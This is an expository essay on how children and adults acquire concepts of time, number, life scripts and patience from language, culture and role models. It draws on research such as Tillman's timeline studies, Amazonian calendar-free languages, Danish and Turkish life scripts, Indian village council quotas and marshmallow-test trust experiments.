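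Tillman (2019), in *Prècis of Constructing the Concept of Time*, lists the time-related abilities infants start with. By four months, they can tell different durations apart. In their first six months, they can repeat a single action from memory, and later several actions in the right order. They are also surprised when a chain of causes has a gap in it.

Adults have a more abstract idea of time. Zhang and Hudson (2018), in *The Development of Temporal Concepts*, describe a proposal that it has three properties: time runs one way and never comes back, every moment comes before or after every other, and a person can think about a moment without thinking of any event in it. A 25-year-old who signs a pension form relies on the third property, because she is thinking about a year four decades away without knowing what will happen in it.

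### How children learn "tomorrow" and "in a year"

Words like "tomorrow" are hard to learn because the day they refer to depends on when they are said. *Deconstructing tomorrow* (Tillman, Marghetis and colleagues, 2016) cites parents' reports that two thirds of three-year-olds say "yesterday" but fewer than a fifth use it correctly. Among five-year-olds, over 80 per cent say it, but fewer than 60 per cent use it correctly.

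A child who fully understands "next week" knows that it is in the future, that it comes after tomorrow, and that it is about seven days away. To test these separately, Tillman and colleagues gave 109 children aged 3 to 8 a line with a baby at the left end, a grown-up at the right and a mark for "now" in the middle. The children drew a stroke on the line for each of eight expressions, such as "yesterday", "next week" and "last year". The side of "now" on which a child drew each stroke showed whether she knew past from future, and the sequence of strokes showed whether she knew the order. To test knowledge of distance, the researchers compared the children's spacing with that of 37 adults.

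Children learned direction and order together, and distance later. Four-year-olds did better than chance on both direction and order, and half of the children had an adult-like grasp of each by about the age of six. Half had an adult-like grasp of distance by 7.3, more than a year later. Nearly all the children who understood distance also understood order, but only 57 per cent of those who understood order also understood distance.

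Children seem to learn a good deal about time words from the way people talk before they connect them with the time they have lived through. If they learned "last year" mainly by attaching it to something they remembered, such as a birthday party, they should have had a rough idea early on of how long ago it was. Direction and order are easier to pick up from speech than distance is. The past tense in "she sang yesterday" places the singing in the past, and a parent who says that something happened last week and not yesterday shows the order. Testing children with timelines may underestimate what they know, though, because a child can understand "next year" and still be confused by a timeline.

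Children also find it hard to learn how long a "minute" or a "year" is. In *Learning the language of time*, Tillman and Barner (2013) tested children on seven such words, from "second" to "year", asking, for example, whether a person who jumped for a minute or one who jumped for an hour had jumped longer. Four-year-olds did better than chance, but they found a second and a year no easier to compare than units closer in length. This suggests that they knew which units were longer but almost nothing about how long each one lasts. Even six-year-olds often made mistakes on pairs such as three minutes and two hours, in which the smaller unit has the larger number.

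In another experiment, five-year-olds could place washing their hands and a trip to the zoo sensibly on a line by how long each took, but even seven-year-olds struggled to do this for "second", "minute" and "day". Older children did better, but Tillman reports that knowing definitions, such as that an hour has 60 minutes, completely accounted for the difference. This is only a correlation, and children who know the definitions may be ahead in other ways. Still, many of these children seem not to have known how long an hour was until somebody taught them, although they had lived through thousands of hours.

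### What a word for the day after tomorrow adds

German has single words for the day after tomorrow (*übermorgen*) and the day before yesterday (*vorgestern*). English has lost its equivalents, "overmorrow" and "ereyesterday". In *Today, Tomorrow, and Overmorrow*, Steele, Bánki and colleagues (2025) used this difference to ask whether having more time words helps children understand the ones both languages share. They tested 151 English-speaking children in Austin, Texas, and 153 German-speaking children in Vienna, all aged 3 to 7, along with 75 adults as a benchmark.

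Every participant did a version of the timeline task and a new calendar task. In the calendar task, the experimenter put a sticker for "today" in the middle of a row of seven squares and asked the child to place another for "yesterday", "tomorrow", the day before yesterday or the day after tomorrow. If a child put "tomorrow" two squares to the right of "today", the direction was right but the distance was wrong; one square to the left was the right distance in the wrong direction. Children were counted as knowing the exact meaning of "tomorrow" only if they chose the square immediately to the right.

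| What the child had to know | Task | German and English speakers compared | Near and far days compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past or future | Timeline and calendar | No difference found | Little difference, except at age 6 on the calendar |
| Order | Timeline | German speakers ahead at age 3 only | No difference found |
| Distance from today | Calendar | German speakers ahead | Better on near days |
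| Exact day | Calendar | German speakers ahead | Better on near days |

Children improved with age on every measure. On the calendar, the share of stickers on the correct side of "today" rose from 53 per cent at age 3 to 67 per cent at 4, 91 per cent at 6 and 97 per cent at 7. The German speakers were more accurate on exact days for "yesterday" and "tomorrow" as well as for the two days that have single words only in German. Steele and colleagues suggest that a child who knows *vorgestern* is less likely to stretch *gestern* (yesterday) to cover the whole past, much as a child who learns "pink" stops calling pink things red.

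At age 3, children in both groups judged the distance of "yesterday" and "tomorrow" better than chance, years earlier than the timeline studies suggested. This may partly reflect a habit of putting the new sticker next to the old one, which gives the right distance for both words. But the habit can't explain the German speakers' lead, because it would have hurt them on the days further out, where they also did better. Contrary to the overall pattern, the English speakers placed "yesterday" and "tomorrow" in exactly the right square more often than chance at age 3, and the German speakers did not. The groups (22 and 38 children) are too small to settle what happens at a single age.

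Nobody can randomly assign children to a native language, so something other than vocabulary could have produced the German advantage. The researchers did not record family income, parents' education, preschool attendance or general language ability. Parents in Vienna might also talk more about particular days. Two findings make a general difference between the groups less likely. First, the English speakers were better at reciting the days of the week. Second, the German speakers' advantage was mostly in judging distance in time, where extra words ought to help, rather than in telling past from future, which both languages mark with tense. This is reasonable evidence that the words themselves help. A stronger test would be to teach "overmorrow" to a random half of a group of English-speaking four-year-olds and see whether they became better at placing "tomorrow".

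### Tense and the child's own days

Hindi speakers use one word, *kal*, for both yesterday and tomorrow, and the tense of the verb shows which they mean. A child who learned time words only by linking them to events should find *kal* confusing. Maheshwari and Barner (2025) tested this in *Twice Upon a Time* with 112 children aged 3 to 5 in and around Delhi. The children played with red toys one day and yellow toys the next, and were told that another colour would follow. They then had to pick yesterday's toy and tomorrow's toy from a red, a yellow and a blue one. The Hindi learners did better than the English learners.

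The comparison is weakened because the English learners may have heard less of the language they were tested in. Of the 62 English learners, 60 also spoke Hindi, while none of the Hindi learners spoke English. Adding tense to the English questions made no significant difference overall, although four-year-olds did better than chance on "yesterday" only when the question included tense. Even if exposure partly explains the Hindi learners' lead, the four-year-olds among them understood that *kal* can refer to both the past and the future, which they could not have learned just by linking the word to events.

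Children's own experience also helps them use time words. Maheshwari and Barner (2026) ran two experiments with 121 children aged 3 and 4 in the United States and Canada, using the same two-day game and imaginary versions of it. In the second experiment, where guessing would give 50 per cent, three-year-olds identified the real toy from yesterday 75 per cent of the time and the real toy for tomorrow 65 per cent of the time. When they had only imagined playing with the toys on different days, they scored 47 and 46 per cent. So three-year-olds can use these words about their own lives before they can use them about an invented sequence of days. This matters for planning because comparing two possible plans requires thinking about days that may never happen.

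### Whether language makes the concept or names it

Psychologists have long disagreed about how language relates to children's thinking. According to Zhang and Hudson, Jean Piaget held that children come to understand words as their thinking matures, and that language is necessary but not sufficient for logical operations. Lev Vygotsky gave language a more active role. He thought that words let children direct their own attention and make plans, and that children build their thinking out of the symbols of their culture.

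Katherine Nelson, who worked in Vygotsky's tradition, set out four possibilities for past, present and future:

- The concepts are innate, and children express them once they have enough language.
- The concepts mature by themselves, independently of language.
- Children construct the concepts, and language helps by pointing out distinctions.
- Children cannot construct the concepts without language.

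Nelson favoured the third after studying what Emily, a two-year-old, said to herself in bed before falling asleep. Emily used "just a minute" only about being rocked in her crib, because her father used the phrase when he agreed to rock her. She had linked the phrase to that one situation and had no idea that a minute was sixty seconds. Many of her other time words appeared at about the same time as related notions such as possibility and frequency, and Nelson thought they helped to define one another. In *What time words teach us*, Tillman (2019) goes further and proposes that language and cultural learning are the main sources of abstract reasoning about time.

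The experiments can't fully settle the dispute, because researchers mostly have to ask about time in words. A child who puts "tomorrow" in the wrong square may lack the concept or just the word. Some errors do come from not knowing the word. Zhang and Hudson mention one group of four-year-olds who scored near chance on questions about past and future when the stories used words like "yesterday", but above chance when researchers used "did" and "will" instead.

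The answer probably also depends on the concept. Infants who repeat actions in the right order have something like the concepts of before and after, which words could attach to. Days and years follow natural cycles that anyone can notice, but a child experiences seven-day cycles only because the people around her organise work, school and rest that way. A child who grew up where nobody kept weeks wouldn't develop the idea just by maturing. Nelson, too, thought that adults have to teach conventional units such as weekdays and months directly.

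Children also seem to learn from their culture to picture time as a line. Tillman and her co-workers asked preschoolers to place stickers for breakfast, lunch and dinner without first showing them an arrangement. Only about a third made any kind of line, and those who did had no preference for left to right. Kindergartners and adults often arranged the meals from left to right unprompted. Children easily adopted either a horizontal or a vertical line once someone had shown them one, so they were ready to represent time in space but hadn't yet settled on their culture's way of doing it.

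### A people reported to have no weeks or years

The Amondawa, a small Indigenous group in the Brazilian Amazon, are the best-known example of people without calendar units. In Medical Xpress (2011), the psychologist of language Chris Sinha said that Amondawa, like many Amazonian languages, has no numbers beyond four or five, and argued that without numbers people don't have time as "an abstract, measurable 'thing'". The language also has no words for week, month or year, and its speakers refer instead to events and natural changes, such as parts of the day and seasons. *When time is not space* (Sinha, da Silva Sinha and colleagues, 2016) attributes the difference to numbers and to artefacts such as calendars, which let people construct units that don't depend on any particular event. *Event-based time intervals in an Amazonian culture* (da Silva Sinha, Sinha and colleagues) concludes that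 time as an abstract domain is a product of cultural history and not a human universal.

Da Silva Sinha (2018) later reported that three other Amazonian languages have no names for weekdays or months and no word that translates as "time". Their speakers use the water level, a cool breeze or birdsong to say when something happens. They also describe a person's age by stage of life, so a community can expect people to marry at a certain stage without specifying an age in years. These findings support the original report, although they come from a member of the same research team.

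The linguist Pierre Pica objected that linking number, time, tense, mood and space through a single cause seemed hopeless given the diversity of languages. Responsive Translation, a translation company, repeats his objection from BBC News on its blog and adds that Amondawa speakers have no trouble mastering these time concepts when they learn Portuguese. This counts against any suggestion that they are unable to think about measured time. It is consistent with people borrowing calendar units from speakers of another language, but also with Amondawa adults already having the idea and lacking only the words. As with pensions, people who live without weeks have had no chance to learn about them from experience.

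### Quantities without a counting list

The evidence about number is better, because quantities exist everywhere whether or not anyone counts them. Adults share a rough number sense with infants and many other animals. Xu and Spelke (2000) found that six-month-olds could tell 8 dots from 16 but not 8 from 12. The difficulty depends on the ratio, so 80 and 160 are about as easy to tell apart as 8 and 16, while 80 and 81 are nearly impossible to tell apart by eye. To know that there are exactly 81, a person needs some way of keeping track of each item.

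Pica, Lemer and colleagues (2004) tested speakers of Munduruku, another Brazilian language, which has number words only up to about five. Speakers use some of these loosely, and the word for five, which also means a handful, can refer to six to nine things as well. They did nearly as well as French adults at judging which of two large clouds of dots had more, and they could judge roughly how many dots two clouds would make together. But they had trouble when the researchers put, say, six dots into a can, took four out and asked how many were left. They made more mistakes as the starting number grew, even though the answer was never more than two, which they could easily name.

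The Pirahã, also in Brazil, may have no exact number words. Frank, Everett and colleagues (2008) showed speakers ten objects and removed them one at a time, and some began using the word that earlier researchers had translated as "one" when six were left. Pirahã adults could nearly always match a row of objects that stayed in view, but they made errors when the researchers hid the row or dropped the objects into a can. Gordon (2004) had found errors even with the row in view, and Everett and Madora (2012) found the same in another village. Everett and Madora noted that people in the village Frank and colleagues visited had already had some lessons with invented number words.

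These comparisons between societies don't settle whether people need counting words to represent exact numbers, or only a way of life that rewards exactness. Spaepen, Coppola and colleagues (2011) studied deaf adults in Nicaragua who had never learned a conventional sign language and communicated with gestures they had developed themselves. They had jobs and handled money among people who count, so they had plenty to gain from being exact. Yet they could not reliably match sets of more than three objects. Evidently, having a reason to be exact and seeing others count had not been enough for them to acquire exact large numbers. But they had no shared language at all, so their difficulty may not have come from lacking number words in particular.

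Pitt, Gibson and Piantadosi (2022) came closer to isolating the effect of number words. They tested 30 Tsimane' adults in Bolivia, who share a language and a way of life but differ in how high they can count. Each person matched sets exactly only within the range they could count, and estimated beyond it. This is close to an ideal test of whether people get a concept from their culture, though it doesn't rule out that people who are better with quantities learn to count higher. Even so, it is hard to explain why people matched exactly only within their own counting range unless the count list itself helps them do it.

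### Making the grain last until harvest

Suppose a household has 300 kilograms of grain and 150 days until the next harvest. With a calendar and arithmetic, it can divide 300 by 150 and plan to eat 2 kilograms a day. After 60 days, 180 kilograms should remain. If only 150 remain, the household has to cut back to about 1.7 kilograms a day.

The household can do some of this without any borrowed unit. People who have been hungry before a harvest know that the store can run out and that the next crop will come. They can see the store shrinking and eat less if it looks smaller than it did at the same stage of last year's rains. Experience can improve this rule only slowly, because the household gets one result a year, and a bad one might be due to a poor crop, a sick child or mice.

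The hard part is judging how long the wait will be. Gordon found that the spread of Pirahã speakers' answers was about 15 per cent of the number they were estimating. If the household estimated a 150-day wait equally well, it would often be wrong by 20 days or more. A household that expected to wait 128 days would eat 2.34 kilograms a day and finish the grain 22 days before the harvest. The household's error would probably be larger than this, because Gordon's participants were estimating the number of objects they had just seen, and 150 days can't be seen all at once.

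A tally would solve the problem without number words. Someone drops a pebble into a jar each day from when the grain is stored until the next harvest. The following year, the household sets out all the pebbles and deals a cup of grain to each in turn until the grain is gone. Each pebble then has one day's food beside it, without any counting or division. The method requires only one-to-one matching with the objects in view, which Pirahã adults in at least one village could do. Somebody still has to think of using pebbles to stand for days, and most people who keep tallies probably learned to from someone else.

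The household does need a shared unit when its plan involves other people. A neighbour who lends 20 kilograms for six weeks has to agree with the borrower on how much a kilogram is and when the six weeks end. The household also needs a unit when nobody in it has been through the wait before. The pebbles work because this year's wait for the harvest will be about as long as last year's. A woman of 25 who is saving to retire at 65 has no earlier wait for retirement to measure with pebbles, so she has to count in years.

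## The expected course of a life

A person who can count forty years ahead still needs some idea of what those years will contain. Most people expect much the same events: finishing school, finding work, marrying, having children and eventually retiring. Psychologists call a culture's shared expectation of which major events a life contains, and when, a life script. A life story is what has actually happened to one person. A ten-year-old has hardly any life story beyond primary school. If she already knows the script, she probably learned it from other people, since she has never been rewarded for marrying or buying a house.

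### Seven events for a newborn

The usual way of measuring a script comes from Berntsen and Rubin's *Cultural life scripts structure recall from autobiographical memory* (2004). They asked Danish university students to imagine an ordinary newborn of their own sex and list the seven most important events likely to happen in its life. The students also estimated the age at which each event would happen, how common and important it was, and how good or bad. The script consisted of the 36 events that at least 4 per cent of the students named, most often having children, marrying, starting school and going to college. Most of the events were happy and fell between the ages of 15 and 30, and the students largely agreed about their timing. The students listed few unhappy events and did not agree about when those would happen.

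With a cut-off of 4 per cent, an event can belong to a "shared" script even if 24 people in 25 leave it out. *Some personal life events are more prominent than others* defends this low cut-off as a way to detect smaller differences between cultures. *Understanding the reminiscence bump*, a systematic review, mentions one study that denied that scripts are part of people's shared general knowledge. The claim that scripts are shared is safest for the few most often named events, which more than half of people usually include.

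The limit of seven events could also distort the script, since people might use them all on the early part of life. Bohn, Koppel and Harris tested this in *Life happens when you are young* by letting people list more events, which still clustered in adolescence and early adulthood.

### What Danish children wrote about their futures

In *The Reminiscence Bump Reconsidered*, Bohn and Berntsen (2011) studied children's expectations to answer a question about memory. People over 40 remember more from between the ages of 15 and 30 than from the years on either side. Psychologists had mostly explained this "reminiscence bump" by how the brain stores events at that age, for instance because memory is then at its best or because many experiences are new. Bohn and Berntsen suspected that people use the life script to guide their search of memory. Children offered a good test because they have no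 memories of young adulthood.

In their first study, 162 middle-class Danish children, with average ages from 10 in the youngest grade to 14.6 in the oldest, had a 45-minute lesson to write their future life stories. Two raters picked out the events and compared them with a life script collected from adults. Of the 708 events, 559 (79 per cent) were in the script, and these clustered in young adulthood. The other 149 also clustered there, but less strongly. Some of them went with a script event, such as getting a dog as well as buying a house.

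The second study used single words as prompts instead of a life story. For each of ten words, such as "book", "chair" and "telephone", 20 eighth graders wrote down an event from their own future, and then they dated the events. They expected 42 per cent of the 200 events to happen within a week. Only 14 events (7 per cent) belonged to the life script, and these clustered in young adulthood, unlike the rest.

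The contrast matters for long-term plans because the children seem to have used different sources to imagine the near and the distant future. A girl who thinks of next week when she reads the word "book" can draw on last week and on what she has found she enjoys. She has no such experience of being 30. When children wrote about that part of their lives, they mostly wrote about marriage, children and work. Reward learning is weakest over such long delays, so we would also expect people to rely most on what others have told or shown them when they plan that far ahead.

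### Objections to the Danish result

Some of the clustering may have come from the raters. When a child did not mention an age, the raters estimated how old she would probably be at each event, and adults know the script well. The children in the second study dated their own events, which answers the objection in principle, but 14 events from 20 children is very little evidence.

The 79 per cent may also be too high. Bohn and Berntsen counted only the 72.5 per cent of events that both raters had picked out, and a wedding is easier to recognise as an event than something more idiosyncratic. At worst, if none of the roughly 270 discarded events belonged to the script, the share would fall to 57 per cent, which is still a majority.

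A more serious problem is that a life story is a genre with its own conventions. A child who has to write one at school may include a wedding because life stories usually have one. The word cues avoid the genre, but they let children choose how far ahead to look, and most didn't look far. So the two studies differ in both the kind of task and the distance of the events, and we can't tell how much each contributed. It would be better to ask one group of children what they will be doing in the month they turn 30, and another what they will be doing next month, without mentioning life stories to either.

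*Personally meaningful life events from adolescence to young adulthood* gives some reason to think that the conventional answers do not just reflect genre. Young people in a large city answered open questions about important events in their lives, and most of what they reported was positive and typical for their age. Events related to school, education and apprenticeships made up 44.6 per cent. But the young people had already lived through these events, so they could have learned to care about them from their own experience.

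Finally, imagining an event is different from planning it. The girl who writes that she will have two children may intend to have them, or she may just be predicting that she will turn out like most people. Berntsen, in *Always look on the bright side of life*, says that life scripts influence people's plans for the future, which is plausible. But the Danish studies did not track what the children went on to do. They are good evidence that children use a borrowed outline of adult life when they think about the distant future, but much weaker evidence that the outline guides what they choose.

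### When children learn the script, and from whom

Children have a basic script by about age nine. Their knowledge of which events matter, and at what age, grows fastest between 8 and 12, soon after many of them grasp how far away next year is. It stops growing at around 16.

Research reviewed in *The Normativity of Life Scripts and Its Relation with Life Story Events* (Hatiboğlu and Habermas, 2016) suggests that children learn little of the life script from their own experience. Older children and young adolescents learn all the events in the script at the same rate, including those they are too young to have lived through. If they learned the script from their own lives, they should learn about starting school well before they learn about retiring. Adults' knowledge of the script stays about level for decades and declines slightly in old age, although by then they have been through most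 of the events.

Researchers know less about who teaches children the script. Hatiboğlu and Habermas name its transmission between generations as a subject for future work. *Defending the narrative self* describes one likely channel, the ordinary conversations in which adults go over the past with a child and talk about what comes next. They encourage her to look forward to going to school like her older brother, or to marrying and having children of her own, and they ask what she is going to be when she grows up. She can learn from that last question, without being told, that adults have an occupation, that it is part of who they are, and that it is sensible to think about it twenty years early.

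Some adolescents can say where their ideas came from. In the interviews for *Pathways to the development of purpose in life among ethnic minority adolescents*, a 16-year-old Hispanic girl spoke of living "the life that your culture has set for you". She listed a *quinceañera* (a girl's fifteenth-birthday celebration), then marriage, a job and a family to provide for. An 18-year-old boy traced his interest in medicine to watching relatives who were ill or worked in the field. Her account sounds like learning from testimony and his like learning from observation, but both rely on memory and so have the same weakness as the Fijian women's accounts of how they learned their taboos.

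### Turkish families in a German city

Life scripts around the world have much in common. A reanalysis of seven studies from Denmark, the United States, Turkey and the Netherlands found the same three events at the top: having children, getting married and starting school. Further down the list, Turks include military service and circumcision, Malaysians include the pilgrimage to Mecca, and the Japanese include a coming-of-age ceremony. People in different countries can also value the same event differently. Turkish students rated leaving home as bad, while Danish students rated it as good, so a script can include a view about which goals are good as well as a timetable.

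Hatiboğlu and Habermas collected scripts from 415 students aged 20 to 30 at professional schools. One group came from the area around Karabük, a provincial Turkish town, and another from Istanbul. The other two lived in Frankfurt, and one of these was made up of the children of Turkish migrants. The table gives the share of each group that named an event and the average age at which they expected it. A dash means too few people named the event to count.

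| Event | Karabük | Istanbul | Frankfurt, Turkish descent | Frankfurt, German descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marriage | 93%, at 24 | 80%, at 25 | 88%, at 27 | 67%, at 28 |
| Having children | 62%, at 27 | 60%, at 28 | 56%, at 30 | 47%, at 30 |
| Settling on a career | 67%, at 26 | 48%, at 23 | 40%, at 27 | 37%, at 26 |
| University | 24%, at 19 | 40%, at 18 | 61%, at 20 | 40%, at 20 |
| Military service | 32%, at 20 | 32%, at 21 | – | – |
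| Leaving home | – | – | – | 15%, at 22 |
| Retirement | 18%, at 55 | 15%, at 58 | 12%, at 66 | 16%, at 68 |

These students had not retired, so they had presumably learned the usual retirement age by hearing about the rules or noticing when older people stopped working. Hatiboğlu Altunnar and Habermas (2018), in *Life Narratives Are More Other-Centered, More Negative, and Less Coherent in Turkey*, point out that a society's institutions set the timing of schooling and retirement. Students of Turkish descent in Frankfurt gave nearly the same age as their German neighbours, not the age students gave in Turkey. A 25-year-old who expects to retire when the Karabük students do has 30 years to save for a pension, while one who shares the German expectation has 43. Fewer than 20 people in each group named retirement, so the averages are rough, but the gap between the two countries is large.

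The two Frankfurt groups come close to providing a test of the claim about borrowing, because they live in the same city but have probably heard different things at home. Both groups included starting daycare, finishing high school and getting a driving licence, none of which made the list in Turkey. But students of Turkish descent named marriage more often, and nine per cent of them named religious duties such as prayer or pilgrimage, which did not make the German group's list. Leaving home made the list only among the Germans. Students seem to have taken some of the script from German institutions and some from their families. However, Hatiboğlu and Habermas told participants to imagine a baby of their own cultural background, which may have prompted the students of Turkish descent to describe what they thought of as Turkish lives, whatever they expected for themselves. Their parents also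 had about two years less education on average than the German group's parents.

Scripts also differ in how far people agree on them. Hatiboğlu and Habermas scored each student's list by

100 × (f₁ + f₂ + … + f₇) / 7

where each f is the share of a comparison group that named the same event. A young man from Karabük who listed the seven events most common in his own group would score 54, and a German who did the same would score 46. Measured against their own groups, the students of Karabük agreed most and the Germans least. The difference disappeared when the researchers used older scripts from university students as the standard, probably because those students were too unlike the ones in this study.

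Students with a stricter script did not describe their own lives in more conventional terms. When the students listed the seven most important memories from their lives, the Germans' memories matched the script best and those of the two groups in Turkey matched it least. Students in Turkey recalled more bad events, which scripts mostly leave out, but this accounted for only about half of the difference. Their scripts were still mostly positive. Even in Istanbul, where the script was least cheerful, 67 per cent of the events were positive. Hatiboğlu and Habermas take this contrast between memories and scripts as support for the idea that people don't learn the script from experience. The events that matter most to people can also differ considerably from the script. Among Americans, only 46 per cent of the events that students considered most important in their own lives came from the script,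 compared with 70 per cent among Danes.

### Women at the head of the village council

To find out whether other people's examples affect plans, researchers need to see what happens when the examples change. A 1993 Indian law unintentionally made this possible by reserving the leadership of randomly selected village councils for women. *Female Leadership Raises Aspirations and Educational Attainment for Girls* (Beaman, Duflo and colleagues, 2012) compared villages where the leadership had been reserved for two election cycles with villages where it had never been reserved. Because the selection was random, the villages should otherwise have been alike on average. The researchers carried out 8,453 surveys of adolescents aged 11 to 15 and their parents in 495 villages.

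In villages that had never had to choose a woman as leader, both parents and adolescents had higher ambitions for boys than for girls. After two cycles of women leaders, this gap was 20 per cent smaller among parents and 32 per cent smaller among adolescents. J-PAL, a research centre that runs randomised trials of policies against poverty, reports that boys in the comparison villages were also 6 per cent more likely than girls to attend school and 4 per cent more likely to read and write. Girls there spent 79 minutes a day more than boys on housework. By the second cycle, the gap in education had closed and the gap in housework had shrunk by 18 minutes.

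Beaman and colleagues found no sign that young women's job opportunities had improved, and concluded that the leaders had mainly acted as role models. The girls already knew what a career was. The leaders may have convinced them that staying at school could lead to one for a girl from their village, or made them want one. The survey doesn't distinguish between these. There may also be a practical explanation other than jobs. Other research in India has found that women leaders spend more on drinking water and roads, which could save girls time fetching water and make school easier to reach.

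Recent evidence from elsewhere in India also raises doubt about whether villagers see these women lead. *The Limits of Electoral Gender Quotas in Rural Local Bodies* (Karekurve-Ramachandra and Sood, 2026) reports on phone calls to about 1,000 village leaders in Rajasthan. When the seat was reserved for a woman, a male relative answered 85 per cent of the calls and the woman herself only 9 per cent. In seats open to both sexes, 76 per cent of calls reached the elected leader. After a reservation ended in Rajasthan, women were no more likely to win the seat than in villages where it had not been reserved. In Uttar Pradesh, they were only 1 to 4 percentage points more likely to win.

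Karekurve-Ramachandra and Sood argue that if other women can see that the officeholder is a figurehead, her example may discourage them from standing for election. This is a good reason not to assume that the earlier result holds throughout India. But it doesn't refute that result, because the new study measured who wins elections, not what girls hope for, and a teenager may stay at school to get a job without ever wanting to run the council.

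An experiment in rural Ethiopia is more limited but easier to interpret, because the researchers changed only what people saw. They showed some households documentaries about people from similar communities who had worked their way out of poverty. J-PAL's *The Impact of Role Models on Parental Aspirations and Investments* describes a sample of 1,100 households in 64 villages, studied from 2010 to 2016. *Parental Aspirations for Children's Education* reports that six months after the films, parents had higher aspirations for their children's education, and the children were more likely to be enrolled and spent more time in school. *The Future in Mind* (2026) reports that after five years, the households that saw the films had invested more in farming, schooling and assets. The films came with no money, roads or wells, so the households must have changed their plans in response to the example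 or to something they learned from it.

The films featured both women and men, but six months later girls had not caught up with boys. Parents already had high hopes for their children's schooling before the films, and higher hopes for their sons. The films seem to have led parents to plan for more education without changing which children they thought should get the most.

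## Waiting for a larger reward

A farming family that sends a child to school loses the child's work now and may gain money only years later, so the Ethiopian parents who planned for more schooling were also planning to wait. Psychologists use the term delay of gratification for giving up a smaller reward now to get a larger one later. They have mostly studied it in young children waiting a few minutes for sweets. That is much shorter than the wait for a pension, but over a few minutes a researcher can control what a child hears, whom she watches and how the adults around her behave.

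### One marshmallow now or two later

In the best-known experiment, the marshmallow test, an adult puts a marshmallow in front of a child of about four and tells her she can eat it now, or wait until the adult comes back and have two. The adult leaves without saying how long this will take, and the researchers time how long the child waits, often up to a limit of 15 minutes.

Walter Mischel and his co-workers developed the test at a Stanford University nursery school in the late 1960s. At first they used it to study how children manage to wait, rather than to rank them. Mischel and Ebbesen wrote that psychologists were beginning to understand why people choose a delayed reward, but not how they get through the delay. The early experiments therefore varied the situation, for example by hiding the sweets, which helped children wait longer. Follow-ups linked longer waits at age four with better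 exam results and social skills in adolescence. The test then became famous as a measure of willpower, a general capacity that some children have more of than others.

The test also depends on testimony, because the child usually has only the adult's word that a second marshmallow will arrive. Suppose she thinks the adult will bring it with probability p, and that a marshmallow at the end of the wait is worth a fraction d of a marshmallow now. The first marshmallow stays on the plate either way, so waiting is worthwhile if

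d × (1 + p) > 1

If d is 0.8, she should wait when p is above 0.25. If d is 0.6, p has to be above about 0.67. A child who eats at once may be impatient or may doubt the adult, and we can't tell which from her waiting time alone.

Children seem to understand this kind of promise before they are old enough to take the test. In *Infant expectations of instant or delayed gratification*, Luo and Pattanakul (2020) showed 32 infants, averaging almost 22 months old, a woman with a marshmallow in front of her. Infants tend to look longer at things they don't expect. When another woman had promised her a second marshmallow for waiting, the infants looked longer if she ate the first one (25 seconds on average) than if she waited (19 seconds). Without the promise, they looked longer if she waited (31 seconds against 22). The effect was reliable only in the first pair of trials, and the researchers had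 no direct evidence that the infants understood the sentences. But the two conditions differed only in what was said, so the infants must have picked up something from the words.

### Following an adult or a group

Bandura and Mischel (1965) tested whether an example could change how children choose between a small reward now and a larger one later. They first identified which children mostly took the small reward and which mostly waited. Some of the children then watched an adult make the opposite choices, others got only a description of those choices, and a third group had no model. According to *Rotter and Mischel*, a textbook chapter, the children who had a model shifted strongly towards the adult's choices, and the change lasted. A live adult had more effect than a description. Patient children also became less patient after seeing an impatient adult, so the effect can't be explained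 as a reminder to behave well.

Stories may be too weak to have this effect on younger children. *Your wish is my command!* (2015) reports that three-year-olds who heard stories about waiting waited no longer than a control group. The children who used time words more accurately waited longer, but their accuracy and their waiting could both reflect faster development in general.

Other children's behaviour can also affect how long a child waits, even when the child has never met them. Doebel and Munakata (2018), in *Group Influences on Engaging Self-Control*, gave each of 90 American children aged three and four a green T-shirt and told them they were in the green group. The children saw photographs of four others in green and four in orange. Some heard that the green group had waited for two marshmallows and the orange group had not, and others heard the reverse. A control group heard nothing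 about waiting. The median wait was 15 minutes for children told that their own group had waited, 9.5 minutes for those told that it had not, and 3 minutes for the control group.

The main comparison, between children whose group had waited and children whose group had not, was not quite significant (p = 0.07), but it was significant once the researchers controlled for age. In a second experiment, children again waited longer when their own group had waited, and they valued waiting more afterwards. In the first experiment, about a quarter of the children whose group had waited mentioned the groups when explaining why they had waited themselves.

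The short waits in the control group are harder to interpret. Children in the other two groups had all heard that somebody waited for two marshmallows, which is evidence that waiting is worthwhile as well as an example to follow. That evidence can't explain the difference between those two groups, because both had it. It could explain why even children whose own group hadn't waited had a longer median wait than the control group, although that difference was not statistically significant.

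Munakata, Yanaoka and colleagues, in *Group Influences on Children's Delay of Gratification*, found a similar effect in 106 Japanese kindergartners. The children chose six times between one sticker now and three at the end of the session. They chose to wait 59 per cent of the time if their own group, the green group, had waited and 43 per cent if it had not. Before this, some of the children had done a puzzle with an imaginary partner who later appeared in the orange group. These children no longer preferred the green group but still followed its example, so liking the group cannot be the whole explanation.

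The researchers also described pairs of characters, one of whom had waited for a larger reward, and asked which was nicer or would be better to play with. Children whose group had waited favoured the patient character 63 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for the other children. They may have begun to see patience as good in itself, a goal borrowed from their group. But the researchers asked only minutes after the children had learned what their group did, and the children may have been siding with their group.

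### Adults who keep or break their word

If children wait because they believe the adult, they should wait less when the adult has been unreliable. Kidd, Palmeri and Aslin (2013) had an adult promise children better art supplies and then either bring them or return with only an apology. When the same adult offered a second marshmallow for waiting, children who had received the supplies waited about 12 minutes on average, while children who had received only the apology waited about 3.

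Pesch and Koenig (2018), in *Varieties of trust in preschoolers’ learning and practical decisions*, separated what the adult intended from what she delivered. They assigned 75 three- and four-year-olds to one of three conditions. Each child sat with a jar of worn crayons, and later with one small sticker, while the adult went to look for something better.

| What the adult said before leaving | What she did on returning | Average wait for the marshmallow | Share who waited 15 minutes |
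|---|---|---|---|
| She wanted the child to have the best supplies | Brought them | 734 seconds | 72% |
| She wanted the child to have the best supplies | Apologised that there were none | 535 seconds | 40% |
| She wanted the best supplies for herself | Brought another set and said she had kept the best | 394 seconds | 28% |

Only the adult who came back with nothing had strictly broken a promise. Yet children waited 535 seconds for her and only 394 for the selfish adult, who did bring something. Pesch and Koenig report that both groups waited significantly less than the children who got the best supplies, but they don't report a test of the difference between the two groups, so it could be chance.

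Reward learning could explain part of this result. Every child had already waited twice for the adult, and those who got nothing may have learned from their own disappointment that waiting brings no reward. This explanation fits the selfish adult's case less well, because waiting for her did bring new supplies. Pesch and Koenig also mention an experiment that avoids the problem, in which preschoolers were less likely to wait for an adult who had lied about doing something wrong than for one who had told the truth. These children had lost nothing because of the lie, so they must have drawn a conclusion about the adult from what they observed.

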